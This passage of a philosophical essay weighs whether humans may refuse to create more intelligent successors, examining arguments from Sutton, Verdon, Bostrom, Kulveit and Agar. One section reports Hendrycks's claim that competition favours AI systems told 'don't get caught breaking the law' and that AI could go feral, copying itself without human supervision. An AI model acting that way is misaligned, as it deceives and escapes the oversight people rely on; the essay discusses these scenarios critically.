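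Enhanced humans would have a better claim, but it could weaken with time. *Weak transhumanism*, which defends changing people by many moderate steps, considers the objection that humanity would lose something even if each step went well, because radically enhanced people might no longer be able to relate to their unenhanced ancestors or learn from their experiences. The paper initially responds that they surely could, and that they would be interested in how they came to be what they are. But interest may not be enough, since we are interested in how we came from fish and don't regard fish as earlier members of our society.

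Alternatively, successors might form a society of their own. They could then claim the same right of self-government that we do, and it would be hypocritical to deny it to them if they were persons. But they would have this right only once they existed, so it wouldn't oblige us to create them. Similarly, the people of Iceland have a right to govern Iceland, but that doesn't mean anyone in the year 800 was obliged to settle there so that there could be Icelanders.

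Walzer thought a democracy had to offer citizenship to the foreign workers it brings in, since otherwise its citizens would rule over them like tyrants. If successors were persons, we likewise could not build them as a permanent class of servants. We would have to treat them as equals or leave them free to go their own way. A people therefore has good reason to decide whether to create successors before any exist, while it can still decline without wronging any resident.

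### The same claim from ruling groups

The history of the right to control membership should make anyone uneasy about relying on it. In 1959 Swiss men, then the existing electorate, voted by two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and women had to wait until 1971. The United States barred Chinese labourers in 1882, and Australia kept out non-European immigrants for much of the twentieth century. Ruling groups have often said that newcomers would change the community beyond recognition, and sometimes they were right, but it was still wrong to exclude the newcomers. Humans who say the same about successors might be another privileged group defending its position.

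One could reply that Swiss women already existed, and that the injustice was that they lived under laws they had no part in making. Nobody rules over a being that never exists. But ruling groups have also tried to prevent people from existing. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, partly to prevent the birth of people of a kind the lawmakers despised. We condemn those laws, although their targets included children who never existed.

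The harm the states did to living people is enough to explain the condemnation. Surgeons sterilized men and women without their consent. If they had all freely chosen to remain childless, the same children would never have been born, and nobody would have been wronged. The laws were also wrong in part because they expressed contempt. A ban on successors that expressed contempt for artificial minds as such would be ugly, but people who fear for their children can oppose building successors without despising anyone.

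It also matters what the members stand to lose. When Swiss women gained the vote in 1971, men went from holding all the votes to holding about half, but they lost nothing they had been entitled to. Successors far more intelligent than we are might leave us with no effective share of power, even if our votes still counted on paper, just as a child's vote would count for little in a family where the adults could talk her into anything. A group is entitled to object to losing an equal say, but not to losing a monopoly. If successors could live with us on equal terms, this defence would fail, and the comparison with the Swiss men would be harder to answer.

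### What deliberation demands

Nobody blames apes for failing to consider what would have been good for humans, because apes couldn't deliberate about it. Humans can deliberate, so they can be blamed for doing it badly. If they claim the right to decide about successors because they can weigh reasons, they must weigh them, including the reasons that favor the successors.

A successionist may argue from this that we have a duty to create successors, because we can see that they might live splendid lives, and beings who can see a great good are obliged to bring it about. But a duty to consider something isn't a duty to accept it. A hospital board that receives a proposal for a new ward has to read it and listen to the doctors, but it can then turn the proposal down without wronging them. Similarly, our ability to consider a good doesn't settle whether it is so great that no one could reasonably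 turn it down. That depends on how much the good is worth and who would have to bear the burdens of bringing it about.

Humans can deliberate about a ban, as apes could not, and this does bring more modest duties. Those who want a ban have to explain their reasons to the people who would lose by it. They have to find out whether successors would be dangerous, and can't rest their case on how chimpanzees have fared. They also have to keep checking whether the ban is still justified, because the good reasons for it may be gone thirty years later.

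## Whether evolution, history or the universe favours the successor

Keeping a ban under review makes sense only if a ban could work. If successors were bound to arrive whatever people decided, there would be nothing to deliberate about. Some successionists believe both that successors are inevitable and that people should welcome them.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview, asked him about succession, and Sutton answered with an argument in four steps:

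1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to machines or augmented humans is inevitable. He told Patel that it could still turn out well or badly, and separately encouraged people to think positively about it. He links inevitability more closely to a positive view in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk he gave in February 2026. He writes that one can view AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced".

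If more intelligent successors are inevitable, trying to prevent them is futile, but a futile act need not be wrong. Everyone now alive will die, yet this is no reason to embrace death, and doctors do nothing wrong by delaying it. People would also have no duty to help successors along, since they would come anyway.

A futile ban could still be wrong, because governments that inspected laboratories and jailed researchers with no hope of success would be hurting people for nothing. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton opposes central control of AI, and he may have something like this in mind. But this objection is about harm to living people, and it would apply to any harsh and useless law.

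### Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton thinks all four steps are sure to happen. His conclusion depends on all of them, so modest doubts about each add up. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 66% chance.

Preventing the creation of more intelligent successors requires people to agree on only one prohibition, even though they disagree about how the world should be run. Countries that agreed on little else ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But replacing those chemicals was much easier than giving up a technology that could bring wealth and military power. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built them. So a ban on successors might well fail, but it isn't certain to.

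In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Nick Bostrom (2024) takes seriously the possibility that humans will never build superintelligence, which he is inclined to think would be a loss. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, the leading developer stops voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms, and the pause ends by itself as competitors catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium. Bostrom thinks the moratorium is more likely to become permanent, because opinion may harden and the agencies that enforce it may grow stronger.

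The predictions that researchers will understand intelligence and then surpass the human level are plausible if research continues. BetaKit reports that Sutton had earlier put the chance of something like human-level general AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. But these are forecasts of what researchers will do if nobody stops them, so they can't show that stopping them is impossible.

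Power often doesn't go to the most intelligent humans. Few heads of government, for example, are the cleverest people in their countries. The gap between successors and humans might be too large for this comparison to be useful. Even so, Sutton claims in his last step only that successors would end up with more resources and power than we have. Humans might go on living beside them, so the argument would not establish replacement even if every step were true.

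### The four ages of the universe

Some of Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are about people. He told Patel that humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building an intelligent machine would be a triumph for that effort. He then asked his listeners to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages. In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life, which is now giving rise to designed beings.

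He considers this last change major because living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. A couple can produce an intelligent child while knowing nothing about neurons. He thinks people could understand a designed intelligence and so change it quickly and in many ways, and that it could design further minds itself. He calls the outcome an "unalloyed good", according to *Experience beats knowledge*, a report by the National University of Singapore.

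A later stage in the universe's history is not always better than an earlier one. Astronomers expect the sun to swell in several billion years and leave the earth a scorched rock, which would be a later stage but not one to be proud of. Sutton's list seems to show progress because it includes the changes that led to us and our machines, and leaves out collapsed stars and planets where nothing ever lived.

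BetaKit also reports Sutton's claim that creating intelligent machines is part of humanity's role in the universe. An actor has a role because a playwright wrote it. Unless somebody gave humans a role, the word can only describe what humans happen to do, and they could do something else. The history of the universe also does not determine how we regard the machines if, as Sutton told Patel, we can choose to see them as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

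### Entropy and the "will of the universe"

Guillaume Verdon's case for accelerating AI begins with physics. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Using it turns it into waste heat and increases entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon infers from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Living things do this, intelligent living things do it better, and a civilisation of machines across the stars would do it on an enormous scale. Verdon writes that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe".

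*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, checks England's derivation and finds no mistakes, but argues that Verdon infers far too much from it. England starts from Gavin Crooks's 1999 result that a process is *e*^S times as likely as the same process running backwards, where S is the entropy it adds to its surroundings, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. If S is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely. This is why a rolling billiard ball slows down and warms the cloth, but the cloth never cools down and sets the ball rolling.

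England extends the result to compare two states in which a system might end up. If other things are equal, the system is more likely to end up in the state it dissipates more energy to reach. Other things are seldom equal, because the comparison also depends on how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, and how much the dissipation varies between paths.

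The post applies this to the earth, where life makes hardly any difference to the total because sunlight eventually becomes heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare rock. Mercury, which is smaller than the earth but closer to the sun, receives roughly as much sunlight in all, and nothing lives there. England's theory also assumes that an outside source of energy drives the system, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has none. Life may be likely in the right conditions, but one has to study the chemistry of each place to find out.

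### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if Verdon were right about the physics, it wouldn't follow that people should do what the universe favours. A reader who commented on his notes imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but he hasn't given a reason to let her die.

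David Hume pointed out in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that statements about what is don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. An argument from one to the other needs a further premise about what people ought to do, and the dispute is usually about that premise.

The simplest premise that would complete Verdon's argument is that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards. But physicists expect the universe to tend towards a state in which every star has burned out and nothing can live, so the premise would give us some duty to hasten that state. The premise also makes little sense of the idea of obeying the universe. As the LessWrong post remarks, someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey the law of gravity. If people can refuse to build successors, then the universe's tendency to produce them is weak enough to resist.

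A better premise is that intelligence is good and people ought to create as much of it as they can. Verdon comes close to this when he writes that staying attached to the human form is counterproductive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". The argument then depends on whether people should seek that increase. Thermodynamics can help predict which methods would achieve it, but provides no reason to pursue it.

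### What natural selection favours

Evolution does not necessarily favour cleverer or happier creatures, though it may seem a better guide than entropy because it produced eyes, brains and affection. Natural selection takes place when individuals differ, some kinds leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. The kinds that leave more offspring become more common, and biologists call them fitter, even if they have lost organs their ancestors had. Tapeworms, for example, descend from animals that had a gut, but they lost it because they live in other animals' intestines and can do without one.

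Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but the outcome would not be good. He also points out that most of us care little about fitness in our own lives. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible, for example, would spend his time donating to sperm banks.

Bostrom describes a future in which competition slowly eliminates everything of value. People copy their minds onto computers, and the copies compete for work. A copy that needs its accounts done finds it cheaper to hire a specialised arithmetic module than to keep its own ability to add. Later it hires modules for language, and finally for making decisions. Copies that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out to those that don't. The result might be what Bostrom calls an uninhabited society, full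 of machinery far more intricate than a brain, in which nobody is conscious.

Verdon dismisses this worry in his notes. He says consciousness arises when intelligence passes a certain scale, and predicts that unconscious or "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. That may be true, but nobody has shown it. Large corporations solve problems no employee could solve alone, and few people think a corporation feels anything beyond what its staff feel. Even if Verdon is right about consciousness, evolution could still lead to Bostrom's second scenario, in which the workers are conscious but do nothing except repetitive drudgery, because jokes, music and friendship no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom doesn't predict either future, but argues that we have no good grounds for confidence that evolution will avoid them.

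Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that something similar could happen to AI systems quite soon. He expects companies and armies to adopt whichever systems perform best, which will often be the least scrupulous ones. A system told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so over time the second kind will tend to win business from the first. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Hendrycks also thinks many generations of AI could pass within minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

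Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks confuses two kinds of selection. In the wild, selection is blind and usually produces selfish animals. Dog breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and many breeds are gentle because breeders got rid of the dogs that bit people. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is more like breeding, since developers decide which systems to copy and which to discard. Competition doesn't have to make products dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish carelessness.

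This is a good reply to the claim that market competition must produce selfish machines, but it is less reassuring about successors, because a being able to take over humanity's leading place might be hard to control. Boudry and Friederich accept that breeders can also want dangerous animals, just as an army might want a lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision.

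Neither side supports the view that we can rely on evolution to select our successors. Hendrycks argues that it is likely to select badly. Boudry and Friederich argue that things may go well because people choose which systems to build. If so, people can also choose to build none.

Bostrom's conclusion is also awkward for Sutton. Bostrom argues that if the default course of evolution is bad, only a "singleton" could change it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance. It could tax or ban the ways of life that would crowd out worthwhile ones. A country that tried this alone would fall behind its rivals. Boudry and Friederich's example of air travel suggests that ordinary regulation might be enough. But if Bostrom is right, the disagreement between nations that makes succession hard to stop also makes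 it hard to steer towards a good result, so Sutton can't easily rely on that disagreement and be confident that succession will go well.

### Children, reformers and conquerors

One group has often taken over from another in history, and some of these successions were plainly good. Sutton compares the machines to children, who grow up with values that seem strange to their parents. Patel answered that people still try to give their children decent values, and would be alarmed to learn that the next generation were going to be Nazis. Children also usually take over with their parents' blessing, when the parents are old and would soon have stopped anyway. Succeeding someone does not in itself count in the successor's favour, since a son who poisons his parents to inherit the farm early also succeeds them.

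Reforms also displace people. When Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, slaveholders lost power over others that they should never have had, but they kept their lives and their rights as citizens. Abolition was good because it freed people from a terrible wrong, and it would have been just as good if the same planters had gone on running the country. We therefore learn very little about a change from the fact that it displaces an old order. Patel mentions the Industrial and Bolshevik Revolutions, and says that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

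Conquest is also a form of succession. In 1835 two Māori tribes landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where some 1,700 Moriori lived under a traditional law against killing. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the survivors. Sutton warns humans against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first". The Moriori had been there first, but the killing and enslavement gave them much stronger grounds for complaint.

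We should judge each of these cases by whether the people displaced agreed, whether they lost anything they had a right to, and what happened to them. The fact that one group succeeded another adds nothing to that judgment. It also isn't wrong to have no successors. The Shakers, a celibate American religious community, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Their decline may be sad, but they wronged nobody by not having children.

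Sutton seems to accept part of this. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and those who refuse to be succeeded could cite that remark in support of their position.

### Past progress as evidence

A successionist can treat history as evidence about value without claiming that we are obliged to continue its course. Life began without minds. Over billions of years it became more intelligent, and with intelligence came love, knowledge and art. If value has grown with intelligence so far, it will probably grow with the next increase too. This record gives some support to Faggella's hope that successors would reach goods we can't imagine.

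Bostrom calls such a view Panglossian, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, and makes two objections. One is that we could only have observed a history in which life succeeded. Even if life had died out before producing observers on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, the observers on the rest would look back on an unbroken record of progress, just as they would if life nearly always did well. So our ancestors' survival is no evidence that life's prospects are generally good.

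Some progress can't be explained away as a condition of our being here. There would still have been people to wonder about progress if nobody had discovered vaccines or if half of all children still died young. But vaccines and lower child mortality came from accumulated knowledge rather than better brains, so they are evidence for the value of learning more, not of creating anyone cleverer.

Bostrom also objects that a trend can end, even if there was a good reason for it. Historically, intelligence grew in animals that could already feel, so each gain went to a creature that could enjoy it. Artificial minds might be intelligent without being able to feel. Gains in intelligence have also harmed other species. Humans' intelligence has allowed them to raise and kill tens of billions of chickens a year, many in miserable conditions. It is fair to conclude that greater intelligence can bring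 great value, but not reliably for everyone affected. This leaves open whether anyone must create that value.

### What other civilisations might want

Although the universe itself has no will, Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be distant civilisations in an infinite universe, the operators of a computer simulation we live in, or gods. They might have norms among themselves, as nations do.

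Bostrom suggests several reasons we might have to respect these norms. We might suffer for flouting them, they might be part of what morality is, or the host might understand morality better than we do. Good manners might also be a reason, just as a considerate passenger in a railway sleeping compartment leaves the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it.

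Bostrom argues that the host might want us to build superintelligence because a superintelligence could work out what the norms require and would have the power to act on them in our part of the universe. He thinks the host might tolerate a short pause, especially one that made the superintelligence more cooperative, but would probably dislike a delay that greatly raised the risk of our never building one. The host would also have reason to dislike a quarrelsome superintelligence.

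Bostrom's argument, unlike Verdon's, starts from beings who could make a claim on us, but nobody knows whether they exist or what they want. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, another LessWrong post, objects that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what would motivate aliens and artificial minds, and about whether they would all come to think alike. A host that valued quiet neighbours could prefer that we not build superintelligence. Bostrom says only that the host "may" want superintelligence, and he doesn't offer his paper as a complete assessment of what we should do.

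Even if we knew what a powerful host wanted, that would not settle the matter, because people may often decline what others want from them. To explain why such a host might leave us free to choose, Bostrom compares it to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would not give the child a drug to make sure of it. If the child becomes a nurse instead, the parents may be disappointed, but she hasn't wronged them. Humans who created successors to please the host might also be risking their lives, which is far more than the little comfort the passenger gives up by leaving a window open.

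### Why the idea spreads

These arguments seem weak, but clever people find them attractive. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that this is because they ease several discomforts at once. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They are sad that human skills may become obsolete, they don't want to be on the wrong side of history, and they have learned from the last few centuries that new technology usually makes life better. Kulveit compares the spread of ideas to natural selection. People repeat and recombine ideas, and the ones that relieve these discomforts survive, whether or not they are true.

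Kulveit thinks successionism is false, but recognises that this account doesn't show that, and gives separate objections. One is that we should distrust anyone who claims to know the "arc of history", because every genocidal ideology has made that claim. This is a good reason for suspicion, but the phrase also echoes Theodore Parker, an American minister who opposed slavery and believed that the arc of the moral universe bends towards justice.

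The explanation does weaken the evidence from expert opinion. Ordinarily, if many experts believe something, that is some reason to believe it. But if AI researchers would find successionism appealing whether or not it was true, the number of them who accept it is little evidence that it is true.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that one could write much the same piece about the fear of AI, and Kulveit admitted to having similar concerns about how that fear spreads. Sutton made a cruder version of this criticism at a conference in Shanghai. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that people and organisations who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it. Even if some of them are, AI could still be dangerous.

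## Whether successors are wronged by never being created

Successors, unlike the universe, would have many interests that people could damage, especially if they were persons with plans and friendships. Preventing their creation might therefore seem to wrong them, by keeping them from lives they would have enjoyed.

### Nobody to complain

A being that never exists has no interests to set back. A burglar who takes a woman's savings harms her because she wanted the money for something. But a successor that nobody creates never wants anything, and no one exists to be denied a life or to miss what it would have enjoyed.

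If a company buries waste that will leak into a town's wells in 2300, it wrongs the people who will drink the water, though none of them is alive today, because they will exist and fall ill. By contrast, if humans prevent the creation of successors, no successor will ever exist to suffer the consequences.

It is hard to believe that possible beings have a claim to exist, because everyone would constantly be violating it, whatever they did. A small change in a successor's design might produce a different individual, so the number of possible successors has no obvious limit. If they all had a claim to exist, a laboratory that built a million of them would still have wronged the rest, just as parents of ten children would have wronged the children they did not have.

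A successionist may reply that a happy successor would be grateful for its life. If Derek Parfit was right that causing someone to exist can benefit them, creating a happy successor would benefit it. But if the successor is never created, nobody is left worse off, because nobody exists to go without the benefit.

### The procreation asymmetry

Most people think a couple have a powerful reason not to conceive if any child of theirs would have a disease that filled its short life with pain. Most also think that a couple whose child would be happy have no duty to conceive, though they may be keener to. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the procreation asymmetry. Applied to successors, it means that we should not build a mind that would suffer terribly but need not build one that would flourish.

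One defence of the asymmetry, which goes back to Jan Narveson, is based on who could complain about each choice. If the couple have the miserable child, he exists and has a complaint. If they don't have him, or decline to have a happy child, nobody has a complaint. So only creating the miserable child wrongs anyone. This defence considers whoever exists as a result of the choice. The person-affecting view can't explain the asymmetry, because it counts only those who exist whichever choice is made, and so ignores both the miserable child's pain and the happy child's pleasure.

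Johann Frick proposed another defence in 2020, which compares creating people to making promises. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Likewise, Frick argues, we have reason to ensure that anyone we create has a good life, but this gives us no reason to create people so that they can have good lives. On this view, knowingly creating a miserable child is like making a promise one knows one will break.

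The main difficulty is explaining why misery counts against creating someone when happiness does not count in favour. If a miserable life is bad for whoever lives it, a happy life seems to be good for them. Frick's comparison helps only if a happy life is like a kept promise, which merely fulfils an obligation. But a woman who loves her work and her friends seems to have something better than the fulfilment of an obligation.

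Defenders of the asymmetry also can't ignore happiness. Suppose a child's life would contain 80 units of joy and 20 of pain. If only the pain counted, it would be wrong to have him, and since every child suffers sometimes, it would be wrong to have any child. David Benatar accepts a conclusion much like this and holds that being born is always a harm. Almost everyone else wants the joy to make up for the pain. But that leaves 60 units of joy, and defenders have to say that these create no duty to have the child. Jeff McMahan, who named the asymmetry, has discussed the possibility that happiness in a new life can cancel the reason suffering gives against creating that life, without itself being a reason to create it.

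A good can be weighty enough to permit an act without being the kind of good that requires it. For example, the pleasure of climbing a mountain can justify the risk of a sprained ankle, but it doesn't oblige anyone to climb. The comparison with having children is imperfect, since a climber risks his own ankle and parents impose pain on somebody else.

People may not be as neutral about creating happy lives as Narveson was. Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported in 2022 that participants in their experiments thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. But creating happy people can be good without being a duty, just as a larger donation can be admirable without being obligatory. The loss of happy successors might still make prevention wrong for another reason, but that is a question about the value of futures.

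The asymmetry also gives some support to prevention. Nobody can reliably tell whether an artificial mind is suffering, and a developer could copy a suffering mind thousands of times before anyone noticed. That risk is a reason not to build artificial minds. Under the asymmetry, the chance that they would be happy can help justify taking the risk, but it can't oblige anyone to take it.

### Agar's needy post-persons

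So far the successors' moral status has made no difference. One might expect it to matter a great deal if successors would be post-persons, whose moral status is higher than that of persons. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2013), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that their higher status would be a reason not to create them. His argument is about radically enhanced humans, but it would cover an artificial mind with the same standing:

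1. Post-persons are possible, and enough cognitive enhancement would probably produce them.
2. Post-persons could rightly sacrifice ordinary persons for large benefits to themselves.
3. Nobody is obliged to create post-persons.
4. So we should not run even a moderate risk of creating them.

To support the first step, Agar starts from the moral statuses we already recognise. A rock has a status of zero, a sheep has some status, and a person has more. Russell Powell notes in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status* that almost everyone in the debate agrees that a dog given the mental powers of a person would rise in status. Agar sees no reason for the series to stop with us. One could in principle know everything about English, but practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do) can always improve, as mathematics can. Since there are three levels in the small range of minds we have met,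 he thinks it unlikely that there are no more in the limitless range above.

The second step begins with an emergency that Agar borrows from McMahan, in which a nuclear reactor will destroy a town unless a few reactor workers are sacrificed. Agar accepts that the sacrifice would be right. He then adds what he calls supreme opportunities, in which the sacrifice would bring a large benefit instead of averting a disaster. We don't allow such sacrifices among persons. For example, doctors may not kill a healthy man in an experiment, even if they would learn how to treat a serious disease.

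The ban on such experiments may protect the man because he can reason, in which case the arrival of post-persons would change nothing. Or it may protect him because no one involved has a higher status than his, in which case he would lose the protection as soon as someone did. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits how we treat everything of lower status than us. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we conduct lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons who fell ill might want to experiment on us because we would be closely related to them, as monkeys are to us.

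Agar doesn't expect us to receive enough benefits in return to make up for this. Monkeys have helped researchers study Parkinson's disease, but nobody would give a monkey an expensive new therapy ahead of a human patient.

Agar's argument rests on an important assumption that the post-persons would do nothing wrong and would treat us exactly as we deserved. A man they sacrificed could not complain about the sacrifice, but he could complain that earlier people chose to create beings entitled to make it. Agar compares him to someone who goes hungry because climate change has ruined the harvest. The officials who share out the remaining food may have done so fairly, and his complaint is against those who let the shortage happen.

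Agar asserts the third step without arguing for it, but the procreation asymmetry would support it. He describes post-persons as "especially morally needy beings" whose needs we can prevent by not creating them. This resembles Frick's view of promises. For example, a man who can't afford to repay a loan has an excellent reason not to borrow, even if repaying it would be admirable.

Agar concludes that we must not create post-persons. If his argument succeeds, prevention is a duty rather than merely permissible, at least for anyone deciding whether to build one. Refuting him would therefore not show that prevention is wrong. It might show only that creating post-persons is optional, as having children is. His argument also doesn't apply to a successor that is far more intelligent than we are but has the same moral status.

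### Whether there is a higher status to reach

Allen Buchanan, whose work started the debate, doubts that post-persons are possible. As Agar reports his view, personhood is a threshold. A being is a person if it can act for reasons and hold others to account for their conduct, and greater ability beyond that point makes no difference to its moral status. On this view, even a greatly enhanced human would have the same moral status as every other person.

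Agar replies that there can be another threshold above the first. A language school, for example, separates beginners from intermediate students and ignores differences within the intermediate class, but a student who improves enough still moves up to the advanced class. Perhaps all humans have the same moral status only because our abilities differ so little. Jesse Gray's *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (2020) adds the philosopher Stan Husi's argument that it would be odd if a being could lose its high status by losing some rationality, but could not gain a higher status by gaining any amount of it.

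On Buchanan's account, it isn't so odd that greater intelligence wouldn't bring higher moral status. A being either can or can't give and answer reasons, just as a person either is or isn't competent to sign a contract. An expert negotiator may get better terms, but her signature is no more binding than anyone else's. A school offers an advanced Spanish class because there is more Spanish to teach, and Agar would need to explain what purpose a higher level of moral status would serve.

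Agar thinks that we can't say what post-persons are, and that we shouldn't expect to. The bioethicist David DeGrazia had tried to describe them by imagining genetically modified people in 2145 who are superior to us in many ways. Agar answered in *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* (2012) that no such description could convince us, because mere persons can't understand what would qualify a being for a higher status. In *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013), his rejoinder to his critics, he writes that if mice understood practical reasoning well enough to see why persons outrank them, they would be persons themselves.

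People can often understand abilities they lack. Those without perfect pitch know what it is and why it is useful to a violinist. Agar can answer that it is harder to understand why an ability should raise someone's moral status than to know what the ability does. But he concedes that if there were no higher status, we would likewise be unable to describe one. His case then depends on extrapolating from three levels of moral status to a fourth. The three levels seem to reflect two differences that we do understand, whether something can feel and whether it can answer for its conduct. They give us little reason to expect a fourth level based on something we couldn't understand.

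Michael Hauskeller (2013), in *The moral status of post-persons*, is also unconvinced that radical enhancement would raise anyone's status. He regards talk of moral status as mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing we do matters to it. If he is right, we would have to ask what treatment each new ability called for, because moral status is not a further property that enhanced people would gain along with their abilities. Someone who could remember every day of her life might have a stronger claim not to be humiliated, since she would never forget it, but it is hard to see how this would entitle her to experiment on her neighbours. Hauskeller adds that creating post-persons would not be wrong even if they did have a higher status.

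David Wasserman questions another part of Agar's argument, the claim that if cleverer beings sincerely told us they had a higher status, we should believe them. Agar compares this to his accepting that 0.999... equals 1 on the word of better mathematicians, though it still strikes him as absurd. But mathematicians can publish a proof that others check, and they gain nothing if the equation is true, whereas post-persons would gain a great deal from the belief that they outranked us. Many medieval noblemen sincerely believed that they were better than peasants by birth, and a peasant who deferred to them because they were better educated would have been mistaken.

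Gray argues that radical enhancement might even lower a being's moral status. He bases moral status on vulnerability, and expects enhanced people to control their moods and dull their pain, perhaps with computer-operated, light-sensitive proteins in the brain. On his view, they would have a weaker claim to protection because they would be harder to hurt. This seems to confuse how much protection someone needs with how much she matters. A soldier in body armour needs less protection than a civilian, but killing her would be just as serious.

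These objections make the first step of Agar's argument doubtful, but they don't remove every danger to ordinary people. According to Gray, Buchanan himself worries that enhanced people might cooperate in ways we couldn't join, just as bridge players may leave out people who can only play the children's game Go Fish. Enhanced people could then claim a richer set of rights while agreeing that we were their moral equals.

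### Whether the harm would settle the matter

Other critics grant that post-persons are possible and that they might make us worse off. Ingmar Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, objects that what is bad for ordinary persons may not be bad overall. To show that it is bad overall, Agar would have to show that the benefits to post-persons do not outweigh our losses. Persson thinks Agar simply assumes this, and so is biased in our favour.

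This is a fair criticism of Agar's claim that creating post-persons would be a bad thing, because he can't work out the total effect by looking at one group. But a choice can be wrong without being bad overall, if it imposes too much on someone. A surgeon may not kill a patient to save five others with his organs. Agar relies on a similar thought in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* (2013), where he says that large benefits to the enhanced would not morally compensate for the victimisation of the unenhanced, who would be the worst off. However, everyone in the surgeon example already exists, while post-persons would not yet exist when we decided whether to create them, so refusing would take nothing from them.

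Persson had made another objection in *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* (2012), a reply to Agar's earlier book *Humanity's End*. He argues that the harm enhanced people would do gives us a reason to prevent them from existing only if they would not be permitted to do it. If their enhancement also made them morally better, they probably wouldn't do that kind of harm.

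People often have good reason to avoid harm that others would be permitted to do. Suppose a baker owns the empty shop next to hers. A rival who opened a bakery there would be permitted to take her customers, and she would have no right to smash his ovens. But she may refuse to rent him the shop because she would lose customers. We are in her position before successors exist, except that the rival already exists and may be disappointed. Her right covers only what she does with her own property, though. She would need a much better reason to have the council ban new bakeries from the whole town. Agar offers such a reason in the case of successors, since the post-persons he describes might kill us.

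Agar protests that Persson is criticising a more moderate conclusion than the one Agar favours. The moderate conclusion is easier to defend, and it is enough to answer whether humans may prevent the creation of more intelligent successors.

Agar infers from the fate of monkeys that ordinary persons would be worse off if post-persons existed. Thomas Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, first objects that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world where humans did to animals only what morality allows. Such humans might owe compensation to every animal they harmed, and the animals might then be no worse off than if humans had never existed. Agar can't rule this out without saying what beings of higher status owe to those of lower status.

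Douglas then argues that creating post-persons could be justified even if nobody compensated us. He imagines a world with all the animals that now exist but no persons. A God-like observer must decide whether to add persons. They would make life worse for the other animals, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it far from clear that adding them would be wrong, because the value of their lives might outweigh the harm.

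The example is persuasive partly because the observer has nothing to lose. If the animals could understand the choice and make it themselves, we would hardly expect them to volunteer for the laboratory. And even if the observer may create persons, it doesn't follow that leaving the animals alone would be wrong. Douglas claims only that the observer has some reason to create persons. If the observer declined, the animals would have no complaint, and no persons would exist to have one.

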